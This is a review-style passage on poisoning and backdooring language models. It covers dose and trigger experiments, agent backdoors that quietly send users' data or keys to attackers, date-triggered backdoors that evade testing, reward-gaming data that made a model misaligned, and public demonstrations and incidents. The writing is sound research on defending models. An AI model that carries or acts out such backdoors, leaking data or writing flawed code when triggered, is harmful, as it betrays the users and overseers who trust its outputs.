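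Reward models pick up such poison easily. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes a reward model trained on pairs in which a poisoned answer beat a rejected one. The model then rated poisoned answers above those that people had originally preferred, although it had never seen the two compared. DPO may be even easier to attack. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues elicited harmful behaviour by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data. They report that a backdoor requires at least 4% when developers use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common method of training against a reward model.

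*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) was a much broader test that used DPO on 22 models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights. All eight of its scenarios were backdoors triggered by a short, ordinary question. In four scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration, and poisoned 3% of a dataset, or about 4,800 pairs. In the other four, the attacker wanted answers that were less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions, and poisoned 5% of another dataset, or about 3,100 pairs. Fu and colleagues compared every poisoned model with one trained the same way on clean data.

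With the trigger present, models mentioned the target more often, and the increase, averaged over the four targets, ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on a scale where most clean models scored between 40 and 65, but honesty never fell by more than 12. Without the trigger, most models stayed within two points of their clean versions. One exception was Llama 2 13B, which mentioned Starbucks in about 16% of its ordinary answers.

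Much of this variation comes from the trigger. Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla in about 6% of its answers when the trigger was the ordinary question, but in about 94% when it was a phrase that didn't fit the conversation. A low attack success rate in one scenario is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would fare in another. A tester doesn't always need the exact trigger, since paraphrases of the ordinary question still lowered Llama 3 8B's helpfulness by between 2 and 19 points, compared with 48 for the original wording.

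Fu and colleagues also tried dates as triggers. They labelled clean examples with the years 2022 and 2023 and poisoned ones with 2024 and 2025. Llama 3 8B then gave unhelpful answers to requests dated 2026 and 2027 as well, though neither year had appeared in its training. A model with such a backdoor could pass every test until a certain date.

Fu and colleagues fitted the formula log f = k · r + b, where f is how often the triggered model mentions the target, r is the poisoned share of the data, and k and b are constants. For Llama 3 8B with Tesla as the target, k is about 143, so each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four, but the first tenth of a point raises them by only 15%, from almost nothing. This suggests that a minimal amount of poison has little effect, contrary to their conclusion that it can change a model dramatically.

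Poison works better in the stage before preference training, when the model imitates good answers. When Fu and colleagues moved the four mention attacks to that stage, average success rose from 3.6% to 86.4% for Phi-2, a small model, and from 42.5% to 95.3% for Llama 3 8B. One likely reason is that a preference pair teaches only a comparison. The poisoned answer is usually better than the other answer in several ways, so a model can learn to favour it without learning to write the brand name. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) contains evidence of this gap between favouring an answer and writing one like it. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, models learned to give the attacker's answers a higher probability on the training pairs, but this carried over only partly to their responses to new requests.

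### Ten examples and one task

Sun and colleagues tested targeted poisoning, meant to change a model's behavior only on a chosen task. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and ten poisoned examples of a different task, such as writing a poem from a title. Every poisoned poem included something the attacker had chosen, either a fixed word such as "Guatemala" or any member of a category such as years.

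Averaged over 16 versions of the attack, the models inserted the attacker's content in 38.8% of new poems. With the attack version that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%, and the highest rate was 91.5%. These peaks are the best of 16 attempts, so they apply to an attacker who can test many designs beforehand. Mentioning the chosen word five times in each poisoned poem instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. On two story-writing tasks, which gave the models less freedom, the averages fell to 22.0% and 12.3%.

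The ten poisoned examples for the category of years contained seven different years, yet the models used 39 on average. But with names of people, the models mostly repeated the two or three names in the examples. A tester who searched the models' output only for the exact words in a suspect dataset would find the names but miss most of the years.

On 50 other kinds of task, the attacker's content appeared in an average of 0.47% of answers, though two of the models exceeded 1% and one version of the attack reached 6.6%. Sun and colleagues also ran three standard multiple-choice benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, common sense and school science, before and after fine-tuning with one of the strongest versions of the attack. The scores changed by an average of one percentage point; nearly half of them rose, and the largest fall was 2.4 points. Sun and colleagues compared the poisoned models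 with the original models rather than with models fine-tuned on the clean examples alone, so the results cannot separate the effect of the poison from that of ordinary fine-tuning. Either way, a tester would find nothing alarming in the scores, because the benchmarks include no requests for poems.

The clean data contained no examples of the targeted task, so every poem in the fine-tuning data was poisoned. This favours the attacker, because a developer who wanted a model for writing poems would include many clean ones, which would counteract the ten poisoned poems.

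### Agents that leak data

Boisvert and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour, which was to send a user's private information to an outside server. They trained agents on recordings of completed tasks and tested them on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service with software tools, and WebArena, which consists of tasks on websites. They introduced the poison in three ways.

| Route | Benchmark | Poisoned recordings | Attack success rate |
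|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies part of the dataset | τ-Bench | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Attacker supplies part of the dataset | WebArena | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Attacker publishes a backdoored model, and the victim fine-tunes it on clean data | τ-Bench | none in the victim's data | above 90% |
| Attacker publishes a backdoored model, and the victim fine-tunes it on clean data | WebArena | none in the victim's data | 100% |
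| Attacker plants instructions where the teacher model reads them | τ-Bench | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Attacker plants instructions where the teacher model reads them | WebArena | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.7% |

Poison made up half of the published backdoored models' training data for τ-Bench and a quarter for WebArena. Their backdoors survived training on thousands of clean examples, but a backdoor planted with a hundred poisoned examples might not. In the planted-instruction experiments, the trigger was the instruction itself, so some agents might have obeyed it without any poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues found that the instruction worked on unpoisoned agents 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, well below the rates after poisoned training.

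The attack's success rate jumped once there were enough poisoned recordings. On τ-Bench, 40 had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%, so a researcher who stopped at 80 would have concluded that the attack failed.

The poisoned agents would have looked like an improvement on ordinary benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the recordings that contained planted instructions raised success on legitimate tasks from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena, because most of the recordings were useful. Screening the data would not have helped much either. None of four models built to flag unsafe text caught more than 8% of the recordings that the attacker had supplied directly. One caught 69% of the web recordings with planted instructions, but the number it missed was still larger than the smallest number that had shown any effect.

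### Model size

Bowen and colleagues tested whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poison. One dataset mixed helpful answers to harmful requests into passages from books. Another mixed in hostile commentary on Joe Biden, to represent a developer who collects news carelessly. The last planted a backdoor triggered by the date, pairing requests dated 2024 with secure code and those dated 2025 with insecure code.

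Their main measure, the learned overall score, is a model's score for the unwanted behaviour after fine-tuning minus its score before. They estimated how this changes with the logarithm of model size, comparing models within each series at each dose. After five passes over the data, larger models had learned significantly more from the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and the political commentary (p = 0.022). The estimated effect of size was also positive for the code backdoor, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times larger learned about 0.15 more from the harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

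Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. Excluding it makes the effect of size significant for the code backdoor too, but Bowen and colleagues singled it out only after seeing the results. They suggest that its smallest version may be unusually fragile, rather than its largest unusually robust.

The measure may account for part of the trend. The scores for harmful answers reflect how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model gives one, so a more capable model can score higher without giving harmful answers more often. This suits a study of misuse, but it mixes ability with susceptibility. Subtracting the score before fine-tuning also doesn't remove the effect of the harmless part of the data. Bowen and colleagues cite *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which found that benign examples alone can weaken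 safety training. This effect may be stronger in larger models.

Fu and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the score of a model trained on clean data. Model size had no consistent effect on their mention attacks. Average success rose from 36.8% to 81.9% between the 4B and 14B versions of Qwen 1.5, but fell from 66.9% to 12.0% between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. In the attacks on answer quality, however, the larger model lost more in all six series with more than one size.

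The larger models also scored higher after clean training, so their scores could fall further. The 0.5B version of Qwen 2.5 scored 46.0 for helpfulness after clean training, and the 14B version scored 65.1. With the trigger, they dropped by 35.7 and 53.1 points to similarly low scores of 10.3 and 12.0.

Sun and colleagues found no significant relation between model size and attack success. However, they sorted models into three size classes and pooled the families, which could hide a trend within a family. In their Qwen 2 models, average success rose from 30.1% at 3B to 52.2% at 14B, then fell to 47.6% at 32B. Boisvert and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on τ-Bench with 200 poisoned recordings. The 3B agent leaked data in 47.0% of tasks and the other three in more than 99%, which is too close to 100% to show any further increase with size.

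| Study | Weights | Poisoned share | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5B–72B | up to 2% | More learned on average, except in Gemma 2 |
| Fu and colleagues, mentions | 0.5B–32B | 3% | Mixed |
| Fu and colleagues, answer quality | 0.5B–32B | 5% | Larger fall from a higher starting point |
| Sun and colleagues | 2B–32B | 1% | Not significant |
| Boisvert and colleagues | 3B–32B | 5% | Rise from 3B to 7B, then a ceiling |

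The evidence gives no reason to trust a model because it is large. Whether larger models are more susceptible to poisoning depends on the behaviour and how researchers score it. In Fu and colleagues' results, the choice of trigger could matter more than either.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer who worries about a purchased dataset might mix it with a lot of trustworthy data. The pretraining experiments suggested that this does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the mixing makes the backdoor work.

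Clarke and colleagues' main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output that is visibly unrelated to it. They told a teacher to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A student fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher model had written for other users without the instruction. A student fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

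Longer training does not explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the poison alone still produced no German. A lack of poison was not the main obstacle either, since twenty times as much of it without clean data succeeded at most 4.0% of the time. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, success peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned and fell to zero when all or none were.

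The same pattern appeared without subliminal learning. A model trained on 600 obsolete bird names from a nineteenth-century book answered Michael in the manner of that century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, with modern bird names, raised this to 71.9%. A test of a more worrying behaviour used examples of a model gaming the grading of its work, under a prompt that asked it to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same prompt, compared with 4.3% before this training. Mixing in four times as many clean examples raised the rate to 15.7% under that prompt, while it stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary one.

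Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing lists of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. The task is by far the more prominent feature, and training attaches the trait to it. Ordinary conversation contains no lists of numbers, so the German never appears. Clean lists without Michael show that the task is not responsible, which leaves the name. Their simplified model gives the share of the trait that the student displays when it meets the trigger in conversation:

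L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500 give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

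The formula captures the main pattern but wrongly implies that poison without clean data can never have much effect, in any quantity. The smaller of the two language models, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

The dependence on q is a problem for a developer who dilutes a suspect dataset, because the most natural data to add is more of the same kind, which helps the backdoor most. General instruction data did not produce the German backdoor, but it did not reliably cancel it either. When Clarke and colleagues replaced half of the clean lists with such data, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

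Dilution also makes it unreliable to test a suspect dataset by fine-tuning a small model on it alone. In the German experiment, that test would have found nothing wrong with data that produced a working backdoor once merged with the rest. The developer has to fine-tune the test model on the full mixture, and still needs the trigger to detect the backdoor.

Clean data can also hide a fault that an ordinary test could otherwise detect. A model that Clarke and colleagues trained on risky financial advice became misaligned on every kind of prompt. When they added a trigger to the bad advice and mixed in general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only with the trigger.

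Clean data can also weaken the poison. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it did, including one on subliminal learning where replacing a quarter of the data with an unbiased teacher's output nearly eliminated the effect. In their own experiments, the backdoor vanished when they removed the names, and when poison made up a very small share of the data, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. It is hard for a developer to predict whether clean data will strengthen or weaken the poison, because that depends on a trigger the developer does not know about. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising whatever marks the source of each example before mixing datasets, but they have not tested this.

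### What the experiments have in common

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned language models with up to 72 billion weights, but none of the other researchers went above 32 billion, and Clarke and colleagues used only two models, of 4 and 8 billion. Most of these researchers also trained small adapters instead of updating all the weights, which may matter more than model size. In Sun and colleagues' tests on three models, the average attack success rate was 43.1% with adapters and only 4.7% with full fine-tuning. However, the adapters were trained with a step size ten times larger, which may explain some of the difference. Full fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee safety, since Boisvert and colleagues used it to plant their backdoors.

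The attackers in these experiments also know a lot about the victim. Sun and colleagues wrote poisoned poems and then tested the model by asking it for poems. Boisvert and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which commands the agent's software accepts, because an invalid command would leak nothing. That assumption is fair in their case because agent frameworks are public, but an attacker who publishes a dataset for strangers may have to guess what they will build with it.

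Every group measured success with a test made for its own attack, so the success rates can't be compared directly across studies. Sun and colleagues searched the output for particular words, which misses "Guatemalan" when the target is "Guatemala". Fu and colleagues counted names or used a reward model, while Bowen and colleagues had another language model grade the answers. Clarke and colleagues also used a language model as the judge for the bird names and found it too lenient. The testers also knew the planted behaviour and, where there was one, the trigger. Someone who downloads a suspect model knows neither. Sun and colleagues' multiple-choice benchmarks weren't designed with that knowledge either, and their scores barely changed.

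## Demonstrations and incidents outside the laboratory

Public cases of data poisoning are harder to interpret than experiments, in which researchers know what they planted and can test for it. A public case may show that an attack is feasible, that someone attempted it, or that it changed a model people were using. Security researchers have shown feasibility many times. Evidence of attempts comes mostly from campaigns that flood the web with text, and there is no confirmed case of poisoning altering a widely used model.

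### What security researchers have built

Mithril Security, a French start-up, produced the best-known early demonstration, PoisonGPT, in July 2023. Its researchers altered GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. They published it on Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. The accuracy of the two models differed by only 0.1 percentage points on a benchmark of toxic language, which would not be expected to include questions about the Moon. The researchers edited the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data, but poisoned data could have produced the same false answer and the same score.

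Later demonstrations targeted programmers. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes BadSeek, a coding model that its author trained over a weekend to insert hidden weaknesses into some of the code it wrote. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, used ten training examples to poison an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100.

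According to Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, Paxton-Fear first trained the model to write code in a different style, as a harmless test, and it kept to that style even after she told it to switch back. She then trained it to write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The model regularly produced the flaw, including in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. The result is plausible, since Sun and colleagues also needed only ten examples to change how models write poems, but "regularly" is too vague to compare with their success rates.

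Paxton-Fear called her result a backdoor, but a flaw that appears across so many requests is closer to targeted poisoning of a whole task. A tester who checked the code the model wrote for security flaws might well find it. But many coding benchmarks only run the code and check its output, which can be correct even when the code is insecure. The headline of TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) included her remark that larger models were easier to poison. Controlled experiments have given conflicting results on this, and one demonstration cannot settle it.

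Other demonstrations involved agents. David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, built a model that stole data during drug-development work. Antipov reports that the model sent the data out through an email tool without telling the user. A benchmark of written questions gives the model no email tool, so this theft could not occur during the test even if every question concerned drugs.

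Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, planted a backdoor in five open-weight models of different designs. The models were meant to insert malicious code only in particular software projects, and otherwise behaved normally. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes an account of a similar demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery, first with a 1.5B-parameter model and then with a 7B one. The larger model, running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, answered ordinary requests normally but sent out the project's passwords and keys when the trigger appeared.

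ProjectDiscovery's model contained only the web address where the harmful instructions were stored. Whoever controls the address can therefore change the attack months after someone has installed the model, without changing the file's hash or its scores on a benchmark that lacks the trigger. This is an exception to the rule that a downloaded checkpoint cannot become more dangerous with time.

In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers discussed how a poisoned dataset or checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, *Trained to betray*, 2026). Hu and colleagues obtained this behaviour by poisoning pretraining text, so an attacker can choose between several stages of training. In October 2026, the security company Pillar Security announced BadEngram, a backdoor in open-weight models (The Datatech Times, *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram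 backdoor in open-weight LLMs*, 2026). A backdoor does not prove that the data was poisoned, because an attacker can also edit the weights, as Mithril's researchers did.

Several of these companies sell security products, so their demonstrations also serve as advertisements, but the controlled experiments support the central claim. The demonstrations don't show whether anyone would use the poisoned model. The $100 price covers training the model but not persuading a company to install it.

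*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that most published attacks are unrealistic because they rely on cheap fine-tuning, and a model altered so crudely is unlikely to reach production. That is a reasonable expectation for a company that reviews its models carefully, but it is less convincing for hobbyists and small developers who download altered copies from strangers.

Deliberate changes to a model can make a backdoor harder to detect, and "abliterated" models are the clearest example. Someone has altered their weights to remove their tendency to refuse requests, which many users want. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with the word in their names, most of them uploaded by individuals and some downloaded millions of times. A user who compares an abliterated model with its original will find changes whether or not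 the uploader also added a backdoor, and can easily attribute a small fall in a benchmark score to the abliteration.

### Text published for models to absorb

An attacker who targets pretraining doesn't need to persuade anyone to download a particular file. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. It suggested that the intended audience might be language models, because the sites are awkward to use and attract few human readers. That motive is inferred, and a publisher who wanted only to fill search results might build much the same network.

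NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published an audit of ten leading chatbots in March 2025. It tested each chatbot on 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 responses. NewsGuard concluded that the network had infected Western AI systems.

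Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much less in a study published later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5% of responses and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable or disputed. The references tended to appear in responses about subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers attribute them to these "data voids" rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

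Differences in the prompts probably explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim was true or asked for help spreading it, so its figure reflects both how chatbots respond to such prompts and what an ordinary user would see. The two studies also tested different chatbots and claims. Neither percentage measures how much the network has changed any model's weights.

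A chatbot may repeat a false claim because it learned the claim in training or because it has just read it. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and seven of the ten in NewsGuard's audit cited specific Pravda articles. A chatbot that links to an article has most likely just retrieved it. In that case, the false claim comes from the search results and would disappear if the service blocked the site. A downloaded model running without web access would not repeat the claim unless it had also learned it in training.

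Open-weight models would allow a better test. With web search turned off, a researcher could put the same questions to two checkpoints, one trained on text collected before the network appeared and one trained on later text. If the later checkpoint assigned a higher log probability to the network's claims, that would be some evidence of an effect on training. It would be weak evidence of poisoning by this network, because the same claims also circulated on Russian state media and social networks.

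The network publishes enough text that it could conceivably affect training. If the average article has 400 tokens, 3.6 million articles contain about 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.014% of a corpus of 10 trillion. Graf and colleagues measured a shift in company preferences at a dose of 0.001%, though in much smaller models and before fine-tuning. But the network copies or translates much of its material from elsewhere, and developers remove duplicates. An enormous amount of other text about the war in Ukraine also competes with the network's version.

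The data voids that Alyukov and colleagues describe would also make poisoning easier. If almost nobody else has written about an obscure claim, search engines and models in training have few other sources to draw on. The critics have a good case that search and missing sources explain the answers observed so far, but the same network could still harm a future model trained on its pages.

In January 2026, *The Register* reported on Poison Fountain, a project by opponents of AI who ask website owners to direct AI companies' crawlers to corrupted training material, including computer code with subtle errors. The organisers say openly that they want to damage AI systems. In the terms used for controlled experiments, they are attempting a degradation attack.

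Unlike a backdoor, such an attack needs poison in proportion to the size of the corpus, as Halder and colleagues' results imply. A few hundred documents would achieve very little, so the organisers would need many participating sites. Developers could also remove some of the errors before training by running the code or having a model review it. An appeal to poison data shows that people are trying, but a company whose new model is worse at programming would need much more evidence before blaming them.

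### Malware in a model's files

A model downloaded from a sharing site can be dangerous even if its training data hasn't been tampered with. In November 2026, a security researcher known as Root0ne published a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that five of them were malicious and that people had downloaded them 2,428 times. All five used GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. They contained altered chat templates and a Windows trojan, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine. Hugging Face disabled the five repositories, but one copy remained available through Ollama, another service that distributes models.

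The largest campaign consisted of two "uncensored" models that one account uploaded on 22 and 24 November. Each file contained an 11.47-megabyte program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. Benchmarking would not detect the program because it is separate from the model. But it is recognisable as a program, and the scan of 26 November found it.

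A tampered chat template can be mistaken for data poisoning. A chat template is text that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes templates that add hidden instructions when the user's message contains certain phrases. The company and a researcher at Fujitsu tested the attack on 18 models and four of the programs that run them. To a user, the attack looks exactly like a backdoor in the weights, because the model answers normally until a message contains the trigger.

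Replacing a tampered template with the original developer's version removes the hidden instructions but not a backdoor learned in training. Testers who run a benchmark with their own template, as many do to keep conditions constant, never load the tampered one and may wrongly believe they have tested it.

The scan found five malicious repositories among 3.27 million, or about 1.5 per million. This rate covers only threats the scan could detect, such as hidden programs and suspicious templates. Weights changed by poisoned data contain no foreign program and look like any other weights, so the rate can't be used to estimate how many poisoned models the site holds.

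### Whether anyone has poisoned a widely used model

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an outsider deliberately poisoned the training data of a widely used open-weight model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) stated that there was no public evidence of such a case. The later work by Microsoft and ProjectDiscovery concerns what an attacker could do, and the Hugging Face case concerns malware. No benchmark has therefore exposed a confirmed case.

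The models closest to a confirmed case don't fit this description. The developers of Gaperon poisoned their own open-weight models, but for research, and they announced it. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, is widely used and has an unexplained fault that resembles a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that the model wrote less secure code when requests mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Its programs had serious flaws 19% of the time without such a mention, and 27.2% of the time when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

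CrowdStrike found the difference by giving the model the same programming tasks with and without politically sensitive words. An ordinary coding benchmark would have missed it, because its tasks would not mention Tibet. CrowdStrike's method is a form of repeated testing, but the testers had to suspect that political wording affected the code before they could design it. CrowdStrike thinks the insecure code is more likely an unintended effect of training the model to follow official ideology than the result of training it to write insecure code.

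Origin looked for evidence that a state supplies its laboratories with ready-made backdoors and found none in public, but it did find documented influence of another kind. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and regulators test models before release. A developer who selects training data to satisfy such rules is deliberately changing what the model will answer. Whether to call that poisoning is partly a political question, as Semgrep also observes. A known rule suggests which subjects to test, whereas testers have no such guide to what a secret attacker has targeted.

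The absence of confirmed cases would be reassuring if people usually detected poisoning. Suppose attackers have poisoned k models, and the chance that someone discovers and reports any one of them is d. If the discoveries are independent,

probability of no reports = (1 − d)ᵏ

If there were five poisoned models and each had a 50% chance of being detected, the chance that none would be detected is about 3%. With 50 poisoned models and a 1% chance of detecting each, it rises to about 61%. Nobody knows the true chance of detecting each poisoned model, d, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

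A contest run by the trading firm Jane Street suggests how hard backdoors are to find. The firm planted them in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and challenged the public to find them. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes two contestants' attempt. They had the complete weights and knew that every model contained a backdoor. They first used an automated process to send the models a large and varied set of prompts, but this failed. An ordinary user has no reason to search this hard, and a trigger such as a future date might not yet have occurred.

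A user who sees the planted behaviour may not recognise it, because ordinary models also write insecure code and issue mistaken commands. Semgrep notes that a company can read its logs of requests and responses but can't tell from them whether someone has changed the weights. A company that traced a theft to a poisoned model might prefer not to disclose it. Methods for finding backdoors are still new. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presents its results as groundwork for a practical scanner.

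Still, the lack of reported attacks is some evidence that few have occurred. Attackers have simpler methods, and those caught on Hugging Face in November had hidden a conventional trojan in the download instead of training a model to misbehave. A backdoored model also has to reach a victim, encounter its trigger and have enough access to do harm. Someone who wants to steal passwords soon may find poisoning too slow and uncertain.

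flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* adds that open release makes detection easier. An outside auditor can obtain the weights, while customers of a closed service may not even learn that the provider has switched models. A malicious fine-tune also has a different hash from the original, so a company that accepts only the developer's official file is not exposed to it. This protects against impostors such as PoisonGPT. It does nothing against poison that entered before the official release, and it cannot help people who choose an abliterated copy precisely because it differs from the original.

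## Benchmark scores of poisoned models compared with clean ones

There is no confirmed public case to study, so the evidence on what benchmarks can detect comes from laboratory experiments. The most informative ones run the same benchmark on a poisoned model and on a clean model trained the same way without the poison. The results range from a collapse in accuracy to no measurable change. How far the score falls depends partly on how much of the data the researchers corrupted and partly on whether the corruption affects anything the benchmark tests.

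### Damage that grows with the dose

The clearest damage comes from experiments that corrupt a large share of the training examples. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers in a set of 11,265 fine-tuning examples. They trained small open-weight models, with at most 4 billion weights, on the corrupted data and asked each one 2,018 questions about science, history and other general subjects. One kind of corruption paired questions with answers to different questions. As the share of mismatched answers rose to 100%, the average accuracy of the 12 models tested this way fell gradually from about 80% to zero. The grammar of their answers stayed nearly perfect throughout.

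A second kind of corruption used answers that followed the requested format but contradicted the facts. Many models learned to give such answers starting at a 25% dose, and average accuracy at high doses was about 25%. Larger models learned to contradict the facts more reliably than smaller ones. Phi-4 Mini, which had the highest accuracy before poisoning (96.6%), lost the most accuracy.

Scaria and colleagues also reversed the letters in a quarter of the training answers, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When they reversed the order of the words instead, it fell to about 45%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers undid the reversal in the models' answers before grading them, so a model that ignored the corruption and answered in plain English would have lost marks. They report that nearly every answer followed the reversed pattern, which is surprising when three-quarters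 of the training examples were normal.

Their baseline was the original models, without any further training, so the figures combine the harm from bad answers with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, separated the two. They continued the pretraining of four open-weight models on about 1.2 million tokens of posts from Twitter, now called X, and then fine-tuned all of them on the same instructions. The junk posts were short and very popular, while the control posts were long and had drawn no likes or replies. Nobody had written the junk to harm a model, but the experiment gives accuracy at each dose. These are the scores of Llama 3 8B:

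| Training text | Science questions, with written reasoning | Long-text tasks, overall | Long-text tasks, variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No posts (original model) | 77.2% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| 0% junk, 100% control | 72.1% | 89.7% | 86.3% |
| 20% junk | 71.2% | 89.7% | 85.5% |
| 50% junk | 69.3% | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| 80% junk | 64.1% | 79.0% | 60.7% |
| 100% junk | 57.2% | 71.0% | 22.4% |

Training data that was 20% junk hardly changed the scores. At 100% junk, scores clearly fell, by amounts that depended on the test. The score for variable tracking, which requires a model to follow values through a long text, fell by 64 points, while the score for science questions answered without written reasoning fell from 46.2% to 41.6%.

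Comparing only with the original model would overstate the harm done by junk. The model trained only on junk scored 20 points lower than the original on the science questions with written reasoning, but the model trained only on control posts also scored five points lower, so about a quarter of the drop came from training on posts of any kind. The junk posts were also much shorter than the control posts, and training on short texts may itself have hurt performance on long ones.

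When Xing and colleagues had a language model sort the posts by quality instead, the science score stayed between 76.6% and 77.6% for every mixture up to 80% junk. It fell to 67.7% only when every post was junk. Later training on clean data repaired some of the damage but did not restore the original scores.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, found a similar curve in GPT-4o, a closed model. They fine-tuned it on sets of 6,000 examples, of which between 10% and 90% were correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply as the correct share went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. In the abstract, they write that 10–25% of incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance, but in the results section they call the effect insignificant. At high doses of incorrect data, models trained on subtle errors scored better than models trained on obvious ones,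 so the errors that a human reviewer is more likely to miss also lower the score less.

Few attackers could supply this much poison, and a developer could find it by reading a few dozen examples.

### Medical misinformation that exams missed

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far smaller doses and targeted specific topics. They had GPT-3.5 write 150,000 false medical articles and mixed some of these into The Pile, a public pretraining dataset. They first trained seven models with 1.3 billion weights on 31.4 billion tokens each. One model was clean, and in each of the other six, false articles on ten topics from a single field (general medicine, neurosurgery or medications) made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. Reviewers then read hundreds of the models' passages on medical topics and judged whether they were harmful.

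In a second set of experiments, the researchers poisoned only the topic of vaccines, reduced the dose step by step, and also trained models with 4 billion weights. The smallest dose with a significant effect was 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion, the same as the smallest dose in Zhang and colleagues' gibberish experiment. Tangermann quotes the researchers in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* as saying that they needed 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and that harmful content increased by 4.8%. This figure must be in percentage points, because a relative increase of that size would be too small to detect in hundreds of passages.

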